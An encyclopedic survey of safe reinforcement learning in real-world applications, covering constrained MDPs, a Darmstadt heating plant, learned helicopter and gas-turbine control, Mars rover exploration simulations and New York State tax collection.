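# Real-World Applications That Have Defined Safety Problems in Reinforcement Learning

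## What counts as a practical demonstration, and the basic terms

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to choose actions by trying them and adjusting to the numerical rewards that follow, without being shown the right answers. Its best-known successes came in board games and video games, where a losing move does no harm. Since about 2001 engineers have also applied RL to helicopters, gas turbines, tax collection, cooling plants, hospital treatment, fusion experiments and language models, where a bad action can break a machine, break a law or hurt someone. Safe reinforcement learning is the field that addresses this problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's goal as maximizing cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints in both training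 and deployment.

Many of the field's methods are proposed for an application but have never been run in it. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) judged most RL applications to be "merely simulations that do not take safety into account".

### A heating plant as a learning problem

The heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt is a convenient example because *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes each part of it in RL terms. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, a boiler adds more heat, and a storage tank stores heat for later use. A buffer tank sits between the producers and consumers of heat. In production mode, the temperature at its middle must stay between 45 and 85 °C.

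The state is the information the controller has at a given moment: tank temperatures, heat demand, electricity prices and which units are running. The action is what it does next. Every three minutes, the Darmstadt controller sets each power unit and the boiler to off or to one of two temperature settings, and sets the storage tank to charge, discharge or idle, which makes 81 combinations. The reward is a number that scores the result, here the negative of the running costs, with further deductions for temperatures off target and for switching units on. A policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. RL is a search for the policy with the highest reward over the long run. The long run matters because heat stored at noon may not save money until the evening.

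Suppose the policy has found an acceptable way to get through the night with one power unit. It can repeat that (exploitation) or try the other unit, which might work better (exploration). Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* that this dilemma arises because rewards earned during learning count. If only the final policy mattered, the learner could explore freely. That is the situation in a simulator, which they define as software whose interactions have no real-world consequences. A researcher can run many copies of a simulator and reset any of them to any state to retry a decision. The factory has only one heating network and cannot reset it. Safe exploration means exploring on such a system without entering states that cause damage, or states from which no later action can prevent damage.

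### The Markov decision process and its constrained form

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that lists nine obstacles to practical use, write it as ⟨S, A, P, r, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the system moves to state s′ after action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for that action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The long-run reward of a policy π is then

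R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real plants strain the assumption. Three sensors per tank do not reveal exactly how much heat the tank holds, and equipment wears, so that the probabilities P drift over the years. This drift is an instance of non-stationarity.

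Nothing in an MDP forbids anything. An overheated tank merely lowers the reward, and a large enough saving on gas could make up for it. The constrained MDP, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in 1999, keeps each danger on a separate account:

maximize R(π) subject to C_k(π) ≤ V_k, for k = 1, …, K.

As before, π is the policy to choose and R(π) is its long-run reward. K is the number of things to limit. Each has a cost function c_k(s, a), which might measure degrees of overheating or count cold starts. C_k(π) is the policy's overall cost, calculated as a total until the task ends, a discounted sum or an average per step. V_k is the highest C_k(π) that the owner will accept.

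Many algorithms solve this problem by turning each limit into a price, λ_k. The learner maximizes the reward minus the priced costs, r − Σ λ_k c_k, and after each round the price changes by the rule

λ_k ← λ_k + α(C_k(π) − V_k),

where α sets the size of the adjustment and the price never falls below zero. The price goes up when the policy overspends and comes down when it has room to spare. For safety this has an awkward consequence, since a price that starts too low rises only after the policy has broken the limit.

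Altman also showed that the best policy may have to be random. For example, a task might have a single decision, in which hard running has a cost of 2, gentle running has a cost of 0 and the limit is 1. If hard running earns more, the best policy chooses each option with probability 1/2. Half of its runs then have a cost of twice the limit, but the policy still satisfies the constraint because C_k(π) is an average over possible runs.

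### Average limits, step limits and limits during learning

Whether a policy meets a safety limit can depend on how the limit is worded. In a made-up example, a tank must not exceed 85 °C, and a sensor gives eight hourly readings: 72, 74, 73, 76, 91, 78, 74 and 70. The cost is the number of degrees above 85, so it is 6 in the fifth hour and 0 in the others, an average of 0.75 per hour. If the owner tolerates an average cost of 1, the record meets the limit. If the owner requires 85 °C or less at every step, the policy has failed because of the fifth reading.

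Both kinds of limit occur on the same machine in Darmstadt. The manufacturer of the power units asks for a mean runtime of at least three hours to avoid frequent starts, and one short run among many long ones does little harm. It also sets a maximum of 65 °C for the water returning to the units, and this limit applies at every moment. Kushwaha and colleagues also give torque in robot arms and pressure in chemical plants as examples of step limits, since exceeding either even once can do irreversible harm.

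Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven ways of writing such limits. One of them, which lies between the average and the step limit, caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. That probability is hard to compute, but it cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number of overheated hours below 0.01 therefore also keeps the chance of any overheated hour below 0.01. The bound is conservative because a run with ten overheated hours counts ten times in the expected number but only once in the probability.

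The constrained MDP, as written above, constrains a policy π but not the policies the learner tried on the way to it. Suppose the tank reached 91 degrees in the second week of training, but never passes 85 under the finished policy. The finished policy satisfies the step limit, even though the tank exceeded that limit during training. A limit that also holds during learning rules this out, but it is much harder to guarantee. In a table by Wachi and colleagues, one of 18 algorithms that learn by acting under an expected cumulative limit has a proven safety guarantee during training. Seven of eight algorithms built for a fixed limit at every step have one, under assumptions that vary by algorithm. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting the violations of each constraint separately, both during training and after deployment.

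Practical systems often enforce step limits outside the learned policy. In Darmstadt, a run-time monitor, a separate check on the policy while it operates, tracks the buffer tank's temperature. When the temperature leaves the permitted range, the old rule-based controller takes over as a backup controller until the temperature returns to that range, and then the learned policy resumes. Because the switch happens only after the temperature leaves the range, it protects equipment only if damage begins some way outside that range. To prevent short runtimes, the engineers instead removed from the policy's choices any action that would stop a power unit within three hours of its start.

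### Learning from records

Many owners will not let an untrained policy control their equipment. Offline learning computes a policy from logged data without acting on the real system. The behavior policy is whoever or whatever made the logged decisions, such as an operator, an old controller or a hospital's doctors. Off-policy evaluation uses the logged data to estimate how well a different policy would perform. Online and offline learning can alternate. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes online learning within a deployment from offline analysis between deployments, after which the designers revise the algorithm and deploy it again.

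A learner that explores needs to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for each untried setting. The standard deviation is small near settings already measured and large far from them. A cautious learner can then try only settings where the predicted temperature plus two or three standard deviations stays under the limit.

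### Four grades of evidence

Claims about RL in the real world rest on evidence of four grades:

- In routine operation: the learned policy makes decisions in the owner's ordinary business.
- Live trial: the policy acts on the real system or on real people, for a limited time or on a limited part.
- Tested on real records only: researchers score the policy against logged data, and it never acts.
- Simulation only: the policy acts, but on software.

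DeepStock, an inventory system at the Chinese company Alibaba, belongs to the top grade. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that by October 2025 it was managing the replenishment of more than 100,000 products on the shopping site Tmall. The survey also describes a case that used only records. In 2006, Nevmyvaka and colleagues used a year and a half of Nasdaq order data to train and test policies for selling blocks of shares, without placing a live order.

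The Darmstadt plant provides two grades of evidence, one from simulation and one from live operation, and the results conflict. The engineers calibrated a simulator until its energy totals were within 5 or 6 percent of the measured totals, trained the policy in it, and then let the policy run the factory's heating for three days.

| | Simulation (90 days), old rules | Simulation (90 days), learned policy | Factory (3 days), old rules | Factory (3 days), learned policy |
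|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

An 18 percent saving in simulation became a small loss in the factory, where the heat supply also fell further short of its target. The trial had only three days of data and the two controllers started from different tank temperatures, so it does not establish which is better. But it shows that even a carefully calibrated simulator can mispredict the quantity that matters most to the people who need the heat.

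Records can also mislead when they include every action but few of the situations a policy would create. Rawat built an artificial shop, where the true value of every pricing policy was known, and tested how well off-policy evaluation could rank six of them. One log came from discounts drawn at random, so it contained every action. With this log, the rank correlation between estimated and true values was −0.04 for one standard estimator, no better than guessing. With a log from seven different past pricing policies, it rose to 0.70. The best policy offered no discounts, and customers who never see a discount come to expect none. Random discounts hardly ever produced such customers, so the random log contained little data about them. The experiment was a simulation, but the same problem would arise wherever a policy changes the situations it later faces.

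The choice of baseline also matters. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) re-examined three influential learned systems for managing computing services and found that one system's advantage shrank about fortyfold when it was compared with a controller of the standard companies use. A live trial against a weak baseline can therefore overstate a policy's performance as much as a simulator does.

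*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey by Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, uses a finer scale for robots, with six levels that run from validation in simulation through laboratory and field conditions to commercial products. It has no level for tests on recorded data, which are common in medicine and finance, where live experiments are hard to arrange. Rawat sets a stricter test for production use, requiring documents that show what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how its effect was measured. Rawat's survey excludes even Google's data-center cooling system because it lacks a public primary source confirming that RL was in control.

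Most studies fall into the lower grades. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most RL studies of connected systems, such as building automation and traffic management, are limited to simulation. For data-center cooling, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the development of algorithms.

### How applications and research problems come together

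Sometimes the engineers who run a system state the research problem themselves. Lademann and colleagues present their paper as an open call to RL researchers, and some of the difficulties they describe are ones a theorist would be unlikely to think of. For example, manufacturers often do not disclose how their local controllers work. The learned policy also left one of the two power units permanently idle, which may put off operators used to the old rules.

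In other cases, researchers cite an application only as motivation. Wachi and colleagues note that work on enforcing limits at every step, including during learning, is meant for planetary exploration and medical treatment. This motivation is reasonable, since nobody can repair a rover on Mars, but citing it does not show that a rover ever ran the algorithm or that rover operators would recognize the problem.

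Sometimes the problem is defined first and the application comes later, as with video compression. An encoder picks one of 256 compression settings for each frame, aiming for the best picture that keeps the total data rate under a target. In 2022, 23 years after Altman's book, Mandhane and colleagues at DeepMind wrote this task as a constrained MDP. The usual method of penalizing violations fitted badly because no single penalty weight suited all videos and targets. Instead, they had the learner compete with its own past average, comparing first the excess over the target and then the picture quality. In Rawat's account, the learned controller exceeded the target on 20 percent of test videos, against 64 percent for the standard encoder, and the system went on to handle part of YouTube's live traffic. The case supports the mathematics of limits more than any claim about safety, because an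 oversized video file injures no one.

These differences affect what a success proves. When engineers state the problem, a solution meets a real need, though perhaps only at one site. When a paper mentions a rover in its introduction to motivate the problem, its algorithm solves the problem as the paper defines it, which may leave out what makes rovers hard to drive. An application that came later can confirm that an older idea is useful, but it did not define the problem. The origin of a problem and the grade of the evidence also vary independently. The Darmstadt engineers stated their problem from direct experience, which includes three days of live operation.

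## Helicopters, gas turbines and planetary rovers, 2001 to 2016

In the early 2000s several groups set out to fly small helicopters with learned controllers. They needed a model of how the aircraft responds to its controls. No textbook formula predicts this accurately from a helicopter's dimensions, so at least part of the model has to come from flight data. Collecting that data requires flying the helicopter in conditions where nobody yet knows how it will behave, and a mistake can destroy it.

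### Helicopters and the pilot's demonstration

Bagnell and Schneider (2001), in *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*, searched among simple controllers with a fixed structure for one with a high average reward across a distribution of possible models. The usual practice was to fit the single most likely model to the data and compute the best controller for it, as though the model were exact.

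As a made-up example, suppose the flight data leave three models equally plausible. An aggressive controller scores 10 on two of them and −40 on the third, where it tips the helicopter over. A gentle controller scores 6 on all three. A designer who trusts one of the first two models picks the aggressive controller, while a designer who averages over all three picks the gentle one, because the aggressive controller averages about −7. Averaging does not set a limit on the risk of a crash, however. If the third model had a probability of only 1 in 100, the aggressive controller would average 9.5 and be chosen even though it might crash.

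In 2001, Bagnell and Schneider tested their controller on a real helicopter. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, credit them with sustained autonomous hover. Kim, Jordan and colleagues (2003), in *Autonomous Helicopter Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a model, then used it to learn hovering and several maneuvers flown in a competition for radio-controlled helicopters.

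Robustness makes the most of existing flight data but doesn't settle how to collect more. The leading theoretical answer was E³, an algorithm that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It steers the system toward actions and states whose outcomes it cannot yet predict, then switches to pursuing reward once its model is accurate. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) objected that on a helicopter those states include ones that lead to a crash, and that in a chemical plant the same strategy might cause an explosion. They had already lost a helicopter when their human pilot, exploring the limits of flight, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

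Their alternative starts from a demonstration and has no step whose purpose is to explore:

1. A teacher performs the task a number of times. Record the states and control inputs, and calculate the average total reward.
2. Fit a model of the system to all the data recorded so far.
3. Compute a near-optimal policy for that model.
4. Run the policy several times on the real system, recording the data and the average total reward.
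5. If the policy did about as well as the teacher, stop. Otherwise add the new data to the old and return to step 2.

Each policy flown on the helicopter is the best available attempt at the task. Abbeel and Ng reported that none of the many dozens of policies they had flown jerked the helicopter around as the pilot had.

Their proof that the loop ends relies on failed flights improving the model. Step 3 could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the new policy must have performed at least as well as the teacher's in the model. The model is accurate about the teacher's policy because it has plenty of data on the states the teacher visits. If the new policy then does clearly worse than the teacher's in the air, the model must have overestimated its performance, which can happen only if the policy visits states that the model predicts badly. The failed flight supplies data about those states,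 and only a limited number of such failures can occur before the model has no bad predictions left.

A result known as the Simulation Lemma makes the middle of this argument exact. Let U(π) be the expected total reward of policy π in reality and Û(π) its value in the model. Suppose the model's transition probabilities are accurate to within ε on some set of states and actions, and the policy stays inside that set with probability at least 1 − η. Then

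|U(π) − Û(π)| ≤ H²εR_max + ηHR_max,

where H is the number of steps in a run and R_max is the largest reward per step. With H = 100, R_max = 1, ε = 0.00001 and η = 0.001, the model misjudges the policy by at most 0.2, out of a possible total of about 100.

The main theorem guarantees, with a probability set by the user, that the final policy's average reward is at most α below the teacher's. The number of rounds grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/α, the length of a run and the size of the problem. The theorem assumes that there are enough demonstrations and test runs, and that everything except the dynamics is known. It also assumes that the system has either finitely many states and actions, or a next state that is a linear function of the control input and known features of the current state, plus random noise. The teacher need not be good at the task, as long as the demonstrations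 cover the states that some good policy would visit.

The theorem limits the number of failed policies but not the damage from each failure, and a policy can fail by crashing. In the mathematics, a crash is a run with a low total reward, after which the next run begins as usual. The argument for safety rests instead on the observation that policies designed to perform well tend to be gentle, which Abbeel and Ng supported with their own flights. A blog post about the conference talk, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, questioned whether it is wise to build an approximate policy on top of an approximate model.

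The loop did work on real helicopters. Abbeel, Coates and Ng's team collected about ten pilot demonstrations of each maneuver, of which about five were usually good enough to learn from. They then let the computer fly, and whenever the result was unsatisfactory, they added its flights to the data and refitted the model. They could teach a helicopter a new maneuver in less than an hour, and the maneuvers came to include flips, rolls and landings without engine power. Refitting mattered because the basic model's predictions of vertical acceleration could be off by up to 3 g, three times the acceleration of gravity, in aggressive maneuvers.

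This procedure still involved exploration, but the pilot did it for the algorithm. It began with 20 minutes of flight in which the pilot made sudden inputs on each control stick, because such inputs reduce the amount of data needed. Human judgment can also go wrong, as the broken rotor head had shown.

### Turbine states that lead to damage

At high output, a gas turbine's combustion chamber can begin to hum, and strong humming damages the machine. Engineers at Siemens wanted to use RL to improve the turbines' performance, which meant trying settings that operators had not used before. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues defined what it would mean to do this safely. The only earlier approach they knew of that explicitly covered exploration in safety-critical settings was Abbeel and Ng's, which needed a teacher who acted safely and preferably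 near-optimally.

They began by assuming that damage shows up as a reward below some threshold τ. From this they derived a classification of states and actions:

- A transition from one state to the next is fatal if its reward is below τ. An action is fatal if it has any chance of causing such a transition.
- A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens. An action is supercritical if it may lead to such a state.
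- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one of the available actions is fatal or supercritical.
- A state is safe if it is neither critical nor supercritical. Any single action tried there leaves a way to avoid damage.

The important category is the supercritical state, because nothing need be wrong in it yet. Hans and colleagues built a small simulated turbine, BurnSim, to demonstrate this. Its state consists of the fuel supply f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h. At each step the controller can lower the fuel by 0.05, keep it or raise it by 0.05. If f′ is the new fuel level, the new humming and the reward are

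h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)².

The reward increases with the fuel, f′, and includes a penalty that grows as humming rises above its lowest possible level, f′/5. The threshold is τ = −1. Humming is multiplied by 2f′ at every step, so it grows when f′ is above 0.5 and shrinks when f′ is below 0.5.

Consider a turbine at fuel 0.9 and humming 4. The reward for arriving there is 4 × 0.81 − ((4 − 0.18)/5)², or about 2.66, comfortably above the threshold. Suppose the controller now cuts the fuel as fast as it can:

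| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 4.00 | 2.66 |
| After first cut | 0.85 | 6.80 | 1.13 |
| After second cut | 0.80 | 10.88 | −2.04 |

The second cut ends in a fatal transition, and every other pair of actions gives an even lower reward at the second step, so the state is supercritical. The immediate rewards are misleading here, because at the first step raising the fuel gives a reward of 1.41, keeping it unchanged gives 1.27 and cutting it gives 1.13.

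By the same formulas, the controller needs eight cuts to bring the fuel from 0.9 to 0.5, and during that time the humming grows almost tenfold. To stay above the threshold throughout, it must start cutting while the humming is below about 0.73. At that point the reward is 3.23, compared with 3.24 when there is no excess humming, so a learner that used only the current reward would have almost no sign of trouble until it was too late. A turbine held at fuel 0.9 passes the limit within three steps of its lowest humming.

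Nobody can list the supercritical states of a real turbine in advance, so the method estimates them using a backup policy, a controller that returns the turbine to familiar, safe states. Many plants already have an ordinary controller that can serve as the backup, and cooling plants later adopted the same arrangement. In BurnSim, the ready-made backup policy raised the fuel when it was at or below 0.4 and lowered it otherwise.

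Where no such controller exists, Hans and colleagues proposed learning one from recorded data. Ordinary RL is unsuitable because it maximizes a sum. Rewards of 4, −2 and 4 add up to more than rewards of 1, 1 and 1, but the first sequence breaks the turbine. They therefore changed the Bellman equation, the standard formula that defines the value of an action in terms of the values of the actions that can follow it. In their version the value is the lowest reward still to come:

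Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ is a possible next state and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving to it. The inner minimum is the lower of that reward and the worst reward afterward, assuming the controller chooses its later actions a′ to keep the worst reward as high as possible. The outer minimum is the lowest of these values across all possible next states. In the example above, Q_min is −2.04 or lower for all three actions, so none is acceptable.

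The second component is the safety function, which predicts whether an untried action is safe. After each exploratory action, the backup policy takes over and the learner records the lowest reward observed on the way back. To judge a new action, the learner fits a quadratic surface to the records of nearby states and rejects the action if the predicted lowest reward is below −1. A state is supercritical only if no policy can save the turbine, but the safety function depends on the backup policy, so it also rejects states from which only a different policy could save the turbine.

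The learner explores in levels to avoid moving too far into unknown states at once. The starting state has level 0. A new state reached by an exploratory action gets the previous state's level plus one, while a new state reached under the backup policy gets the same level as the previous state. The learner tries every action it considers safe in all the states of one level before moving to the next.

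Hans and colleagues ran one experiment with the ready-made backup controller and another with a backup learned from 324 recorded transitions. The learned backup reduced humming more slowly, so the safety function rejected actions sooner and the learner explored a smaller area. Neither experiment produced a fatal transition. A neural network method then learned a policy from each data set, and both policies matched the optimal policy's average reward of 1.166 per step. A simpler method got 1.164 from the first data set and 1.132 from the second. Restricting exploration had so little effect on reward because the optimal policy stays within the region that the learner could explore safely. The smaller area might have mattered more on a machine whose best operating point lay close to the limit.

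Exploration took about 52,000 steps in the first experiment and 98,000 in the second, according to Siemens's patent application from the same year, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*. At one action per minute, that would be 36 and 68 days for a machine with two state variables and three possible actions. The first experiment also rounded the humming values in the simulator itself to keep the number of states manageable, which Siemens acknowledged would be impossible on a real machine. Hans and colleagues listed error estimates for the safety function as an open question.

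### What reached real turbines

The 2008 paper named a test on a real plant as the next step. The patent covers both real and simulated operation, but the only test it describes uses BurnSim. *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* (Hans, 2014), the doctoral thesis of the 2008 paper's first author, uses gas turbines as its main real-world example but leaves out the safe exploration method.

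In the system Hans described, the learned policy chooses only the turbine's working point, which is how the fuel at each burner divides into separate streams. Conventional controllers then bring the turbine to that point and hold it there. A separate program learns new policies from a database of past operation. Hans considered RL still far from autonomous, because engineers had to monitor the learning and check each policy before using it.

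A later Siemens patent, *Method for the computerized control and/or regulation of a technical system* (Brummel, Dull and colleagues, 2018), does deal with exploration on working turbines. Its inventors, who include Steffen Udluft, a co-author of the 2008 paper, wanted exploration that would not disturb normal operation. The normal controller proposes an action, and an exploration rule proposes an alternative. A simulation model learned from data predicts the alternative's effects, and the controller may use the alternative only if the predicted states stay within set limits, for example on combustion vibration and emissions. The scheme's safety depends on the model's accuracy in conditions the turbine has not yet experienced, where a learned model has the least data.

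In 2017 Siemens began installing an RL system, the Gas Turbine Autonomous Control Optimizer (GT-ACO), for a customer in Asia. Siemens' press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes earlier tests in which an expert first set a turbine by hand for minimum nitrogen oxide emissions and the software then took over. Emissions fell by a further 20 percent within two minutes. The system needed a few weeks of learning on each turbine before it could make useful changes on its own.

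Siemens' *Maschinenlernen* (2017), a profile of Udluft and his colleague Volkmar Sterzing, reports that the system was in pilot operation in the United States and South Korea. According to the profile, the group worked on learning from small amounts of data because a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to produce enough data for the RL methods of the early 2000s. The conference abstract *Autonomous Tuning and Firing Temperature Control for Variable Engine Operating Conditions* (2018) describes how the second version of the system was adjusting combustion in closed loop, with limits on combustion dynamics.

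The current product is the GT Auto Tuner. Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines* reports that nitrogen oxide emissions fell by up to 10 percent when it was used on five turbines at the Jebel Ali power station in Dubai. Each turbine's output also rose by up to 3.5 megawatts, mainly because of a separate module that uses a physical model of the turbine. Siemens Energy says on its product page, *GT Auto Tuner*, that the policy was learned with RL "on collected data".

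These accounts support the conclusion that a policy learned from operating records went into routine use, although all the performance figures come from the manufacturer. None of them mentions the safety function, the backup policy or the levels of the 2008 method, and they give no evidence that anyone used the method of Hans and colleagues to explore on a real turbine. *Introduction to the “Industrial Benchmark”* (Hein, Hentschel and colleagues, 2016) presents a public test problem that the Siemens group based on its experience and designed to be as hard as real industrial control without imitating any particular plant.

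### Safety as the ability to return

The turbine method needs a reward that reflects damage and a working backup policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a definition of safety that requires neither. Most theories of exploration assume that a system is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. This assumption fails for the machines that most need careful exploration, such as helicopters, which cannot take off again after a crash.

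They defined safe exploration as keeping this reversibility with a chosen probability. The learner has a home state s₀ and may have to turn back at an unpredictable time T, for instance because fuel is running low. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would bring the learner home from wherever it is at time T with probability at least δ. This probability covers chance events and the learner's uncertainty about how the system works. They compared this to a novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely if it is switched off.

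Simpler definitions of safety are inadequate. A list of safe states is not enough, because the same state can be harmless under one policy and part of a fatal plan under another. Knowing that some way home exists is not enough either, because the learner may not know which way it is. If the path back may lie to the left or to the right, and a wrong turn is irreversible, the learner is in danger even though a safe path exists.

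A third shortcut is to average all the possible models into one. Suppose a rover faces a slope that it can either always climb or never climb, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying will almost certainly get up. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck for good. Moldovan and Abbeel made this criticism of Hans and colleagues, among others, who judged safety from a best estimate of the system and ignored how uncertain it was. Bagnell and Schneider had made a similar point about helicopter models in 2001.

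Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that is easier to check. It works with the averaged model but subtracts a penalty from each action based on how much the action's outcome varies across the possible models. On the uncertain slope, the penalty lowers the estimated chance of getting up to 0, although the true chance is 1/2. This error is on the safe side, but it can make the learner reject exploration that would have met the chosen safety level.

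With this condition, the calculation first finds the best policy for returning from every state, then finds the policy that learns the most while keeping the estimated chance of return at δ or above. The second stage is a constrained MDP of the kind Altman had studied. The learner repeats both stages after every step, because each step brings new information.

### Learning an unknown limit

A system that is able to return may still be damaged along the way. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) added a safety limit that the system must respect at every step, without assuming that the learner knows in advance which states violate it. Each state has a safety value, such as the margin before a slope becomes too steep, that must stay above a threshold. The learner can take noisy measurements of this value only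 in the states it visits.

The method, SafeMDP, assumes that similar states have similar safety values, because an agent could not act safely if the value could change without warning from one state to the next. It uses a Gaussian process to predict the values of unvisited states, and it needs a small set of states known to be safe at the start.

From there the learner expands the set of states it considers safe. It adds a state only if the lower end of the predicted range is above the threshold, the state can be reached from the current set, and there is a safe path back. It then identifies the states in the set where a favorable measurement could allow the set to grow, takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain of them, makes a measurement and updates its predictions. The approach extends safe Bayesian optimization, which searches for good settings under an unknown safety limit,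 to systems that must travel between trials.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the learner never breaks the safety limit and eventually finds all the territory it could reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the number of states is finite, that the outcome of each movement is known and certain, and that only the safety values are unknown. It also assumes that the Gaussian process correctly describes how quickly those values can change, which someone has to judge before exploration begins.

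### Terrain data from Mars

Both methods were motivated by the Mars Science Laboratory, a NASA rover that must wait for radio instructions from Earth. Moldovan and Abbeel gave the delay as 16.6 minutes, during which the rover could cover about 20 meters. Both teams tested their methods only in simulation, moving a virtual rover over maps of a real part of Mars. The heights came from HiRISE, a camera on an orbiting spacecraft.

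Moldovan and Abbeel used a 2 by 1 kilometer area divided into 20-meter squares and ran each exploration method for 15,000 steps. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. They measured exploration by the reduction in entropy, which measures the learner's uncertainty about the heights on the map.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step (seconds) |
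|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 |

The unrestricted explorer learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. An explorer that required a 0.98 chance of return but calculated it from the averaged model did just as badly. Among the safe explorers, lowering the required chance of return allowed much more exploration. The requirement applies separately each time the explorer plans, so 0.98 does not mean a 98 percent chance of surviving the entire mission.

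Turchetta and colleagues used a much smaller area of the same region of Mars, 120 by 70 meters, divided into one-meter squares. They took the rover's limit to be a 30-degree slope and set the safety threshold at 25 degrees to leave a margin, which corresponds to a rise of 0.47 meters per square. If the model predicts a rise of 0.20 meters with a standard deviation of 0.15, their pessimistic estimate is about 0.41 meters and the rover may proceed. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the estimate is 0.55 meters and the rover has to gather more data first.

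SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe move. A version that respected the slope limit but did not check for a way back soon got stuck. One that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did a random explorer. A version that kept both checks without aiming to expand its territory was safe but covered only a small part of the area.

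This result does not test the theorem directly, because the experiment used a fixed margin of about 1.4 standard deviations instead of the very cautious predictions the guarantee requires. If the model is right, a step that barely meets this margin has about an 8 percent chance of exceeding 25 degrees and a smaller chance of exceeding the rover's own limit. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the Gaussian process to make exploration both safe and thorough.

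The two teams used different climbing limits for the rover, although both cited the same NASA guide to its engineering limits. One used 5 degrees, the most the rover could manage without slipping, and the other used 30. On a real mission this limit would determine which ground the rover could cross, and neither algorithm can supply it. Both simulations also treat height as the only source of danger and leave out loose sand and wheel wear.

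Wachi and Sui (2020) kept the rover setting in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They pointed out that a rover can stay perfectly safe by not moving, but that would be useless for science. Their algorithm first maps the safe region, as SafeMDP does, and then looks for the most rewarding places within it. They tested it on artificial maps and in another simulation with Mars terrain data.

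## Tax collection, online marketing and recommendation, 2009 to 2022

In December 2009 New York State began using RL to decide how to pursue overdue taxes. Law, department policy and the number of staff limited what the system could do, whereas the limits on a gas turbine are physical. Companies also began using learned policies to choose advertisements, prices and videos. A bad policy in any of these systems could not break a machine, but it could take money from the wrong person, reduce a company's revenue or change what its customers wanted.

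### New York's tax collection system

New York State's Department of Taxation and Finance collected over $1 billion a year in overdue taxes. Its staff could write to, phone or visit debtors. They could also file a warrant, which is a lien on the debtor's property, or serve a levy, which makes a bank or other third party hand over the debtor's money. State law required a warrant before any levy. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) describes how the department's call center used to take every unresolved case through the same sequence of phone call, warrant and levy, whether the debtor was habitual or had missed one payment after years of paying on time.

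Tax collection is a task for RL because a warrant comes before a levy. Filing a warrant may bring in no money immediately, so a system that ranked actions by immediate payments would file too few warrants. In an MDP, filing a warrant moves the case to a different state, and the value of filing it includes whatever the department can collect afterward.

The department built the system with IBM. Its state had about 200 features per taxpayer, including the total debt, the tax paid in the previous year, the number of bankruptcy filings and the number of bank accounts or other sources that could be levied. The actions were the collection steps, transfers between offices and doing nothing. The reward was the money collected.

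*Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes how a catalog of about 300 legal and business rules determined which actions the policy could take in each case. One rule prohibited a levy without a warrant in force, and another prohibited letters to anyone who had an active promise to pay within 30 days. The Darmstadt engineers later restricted actions in the same way, removing those that would stop a power unit too soon.

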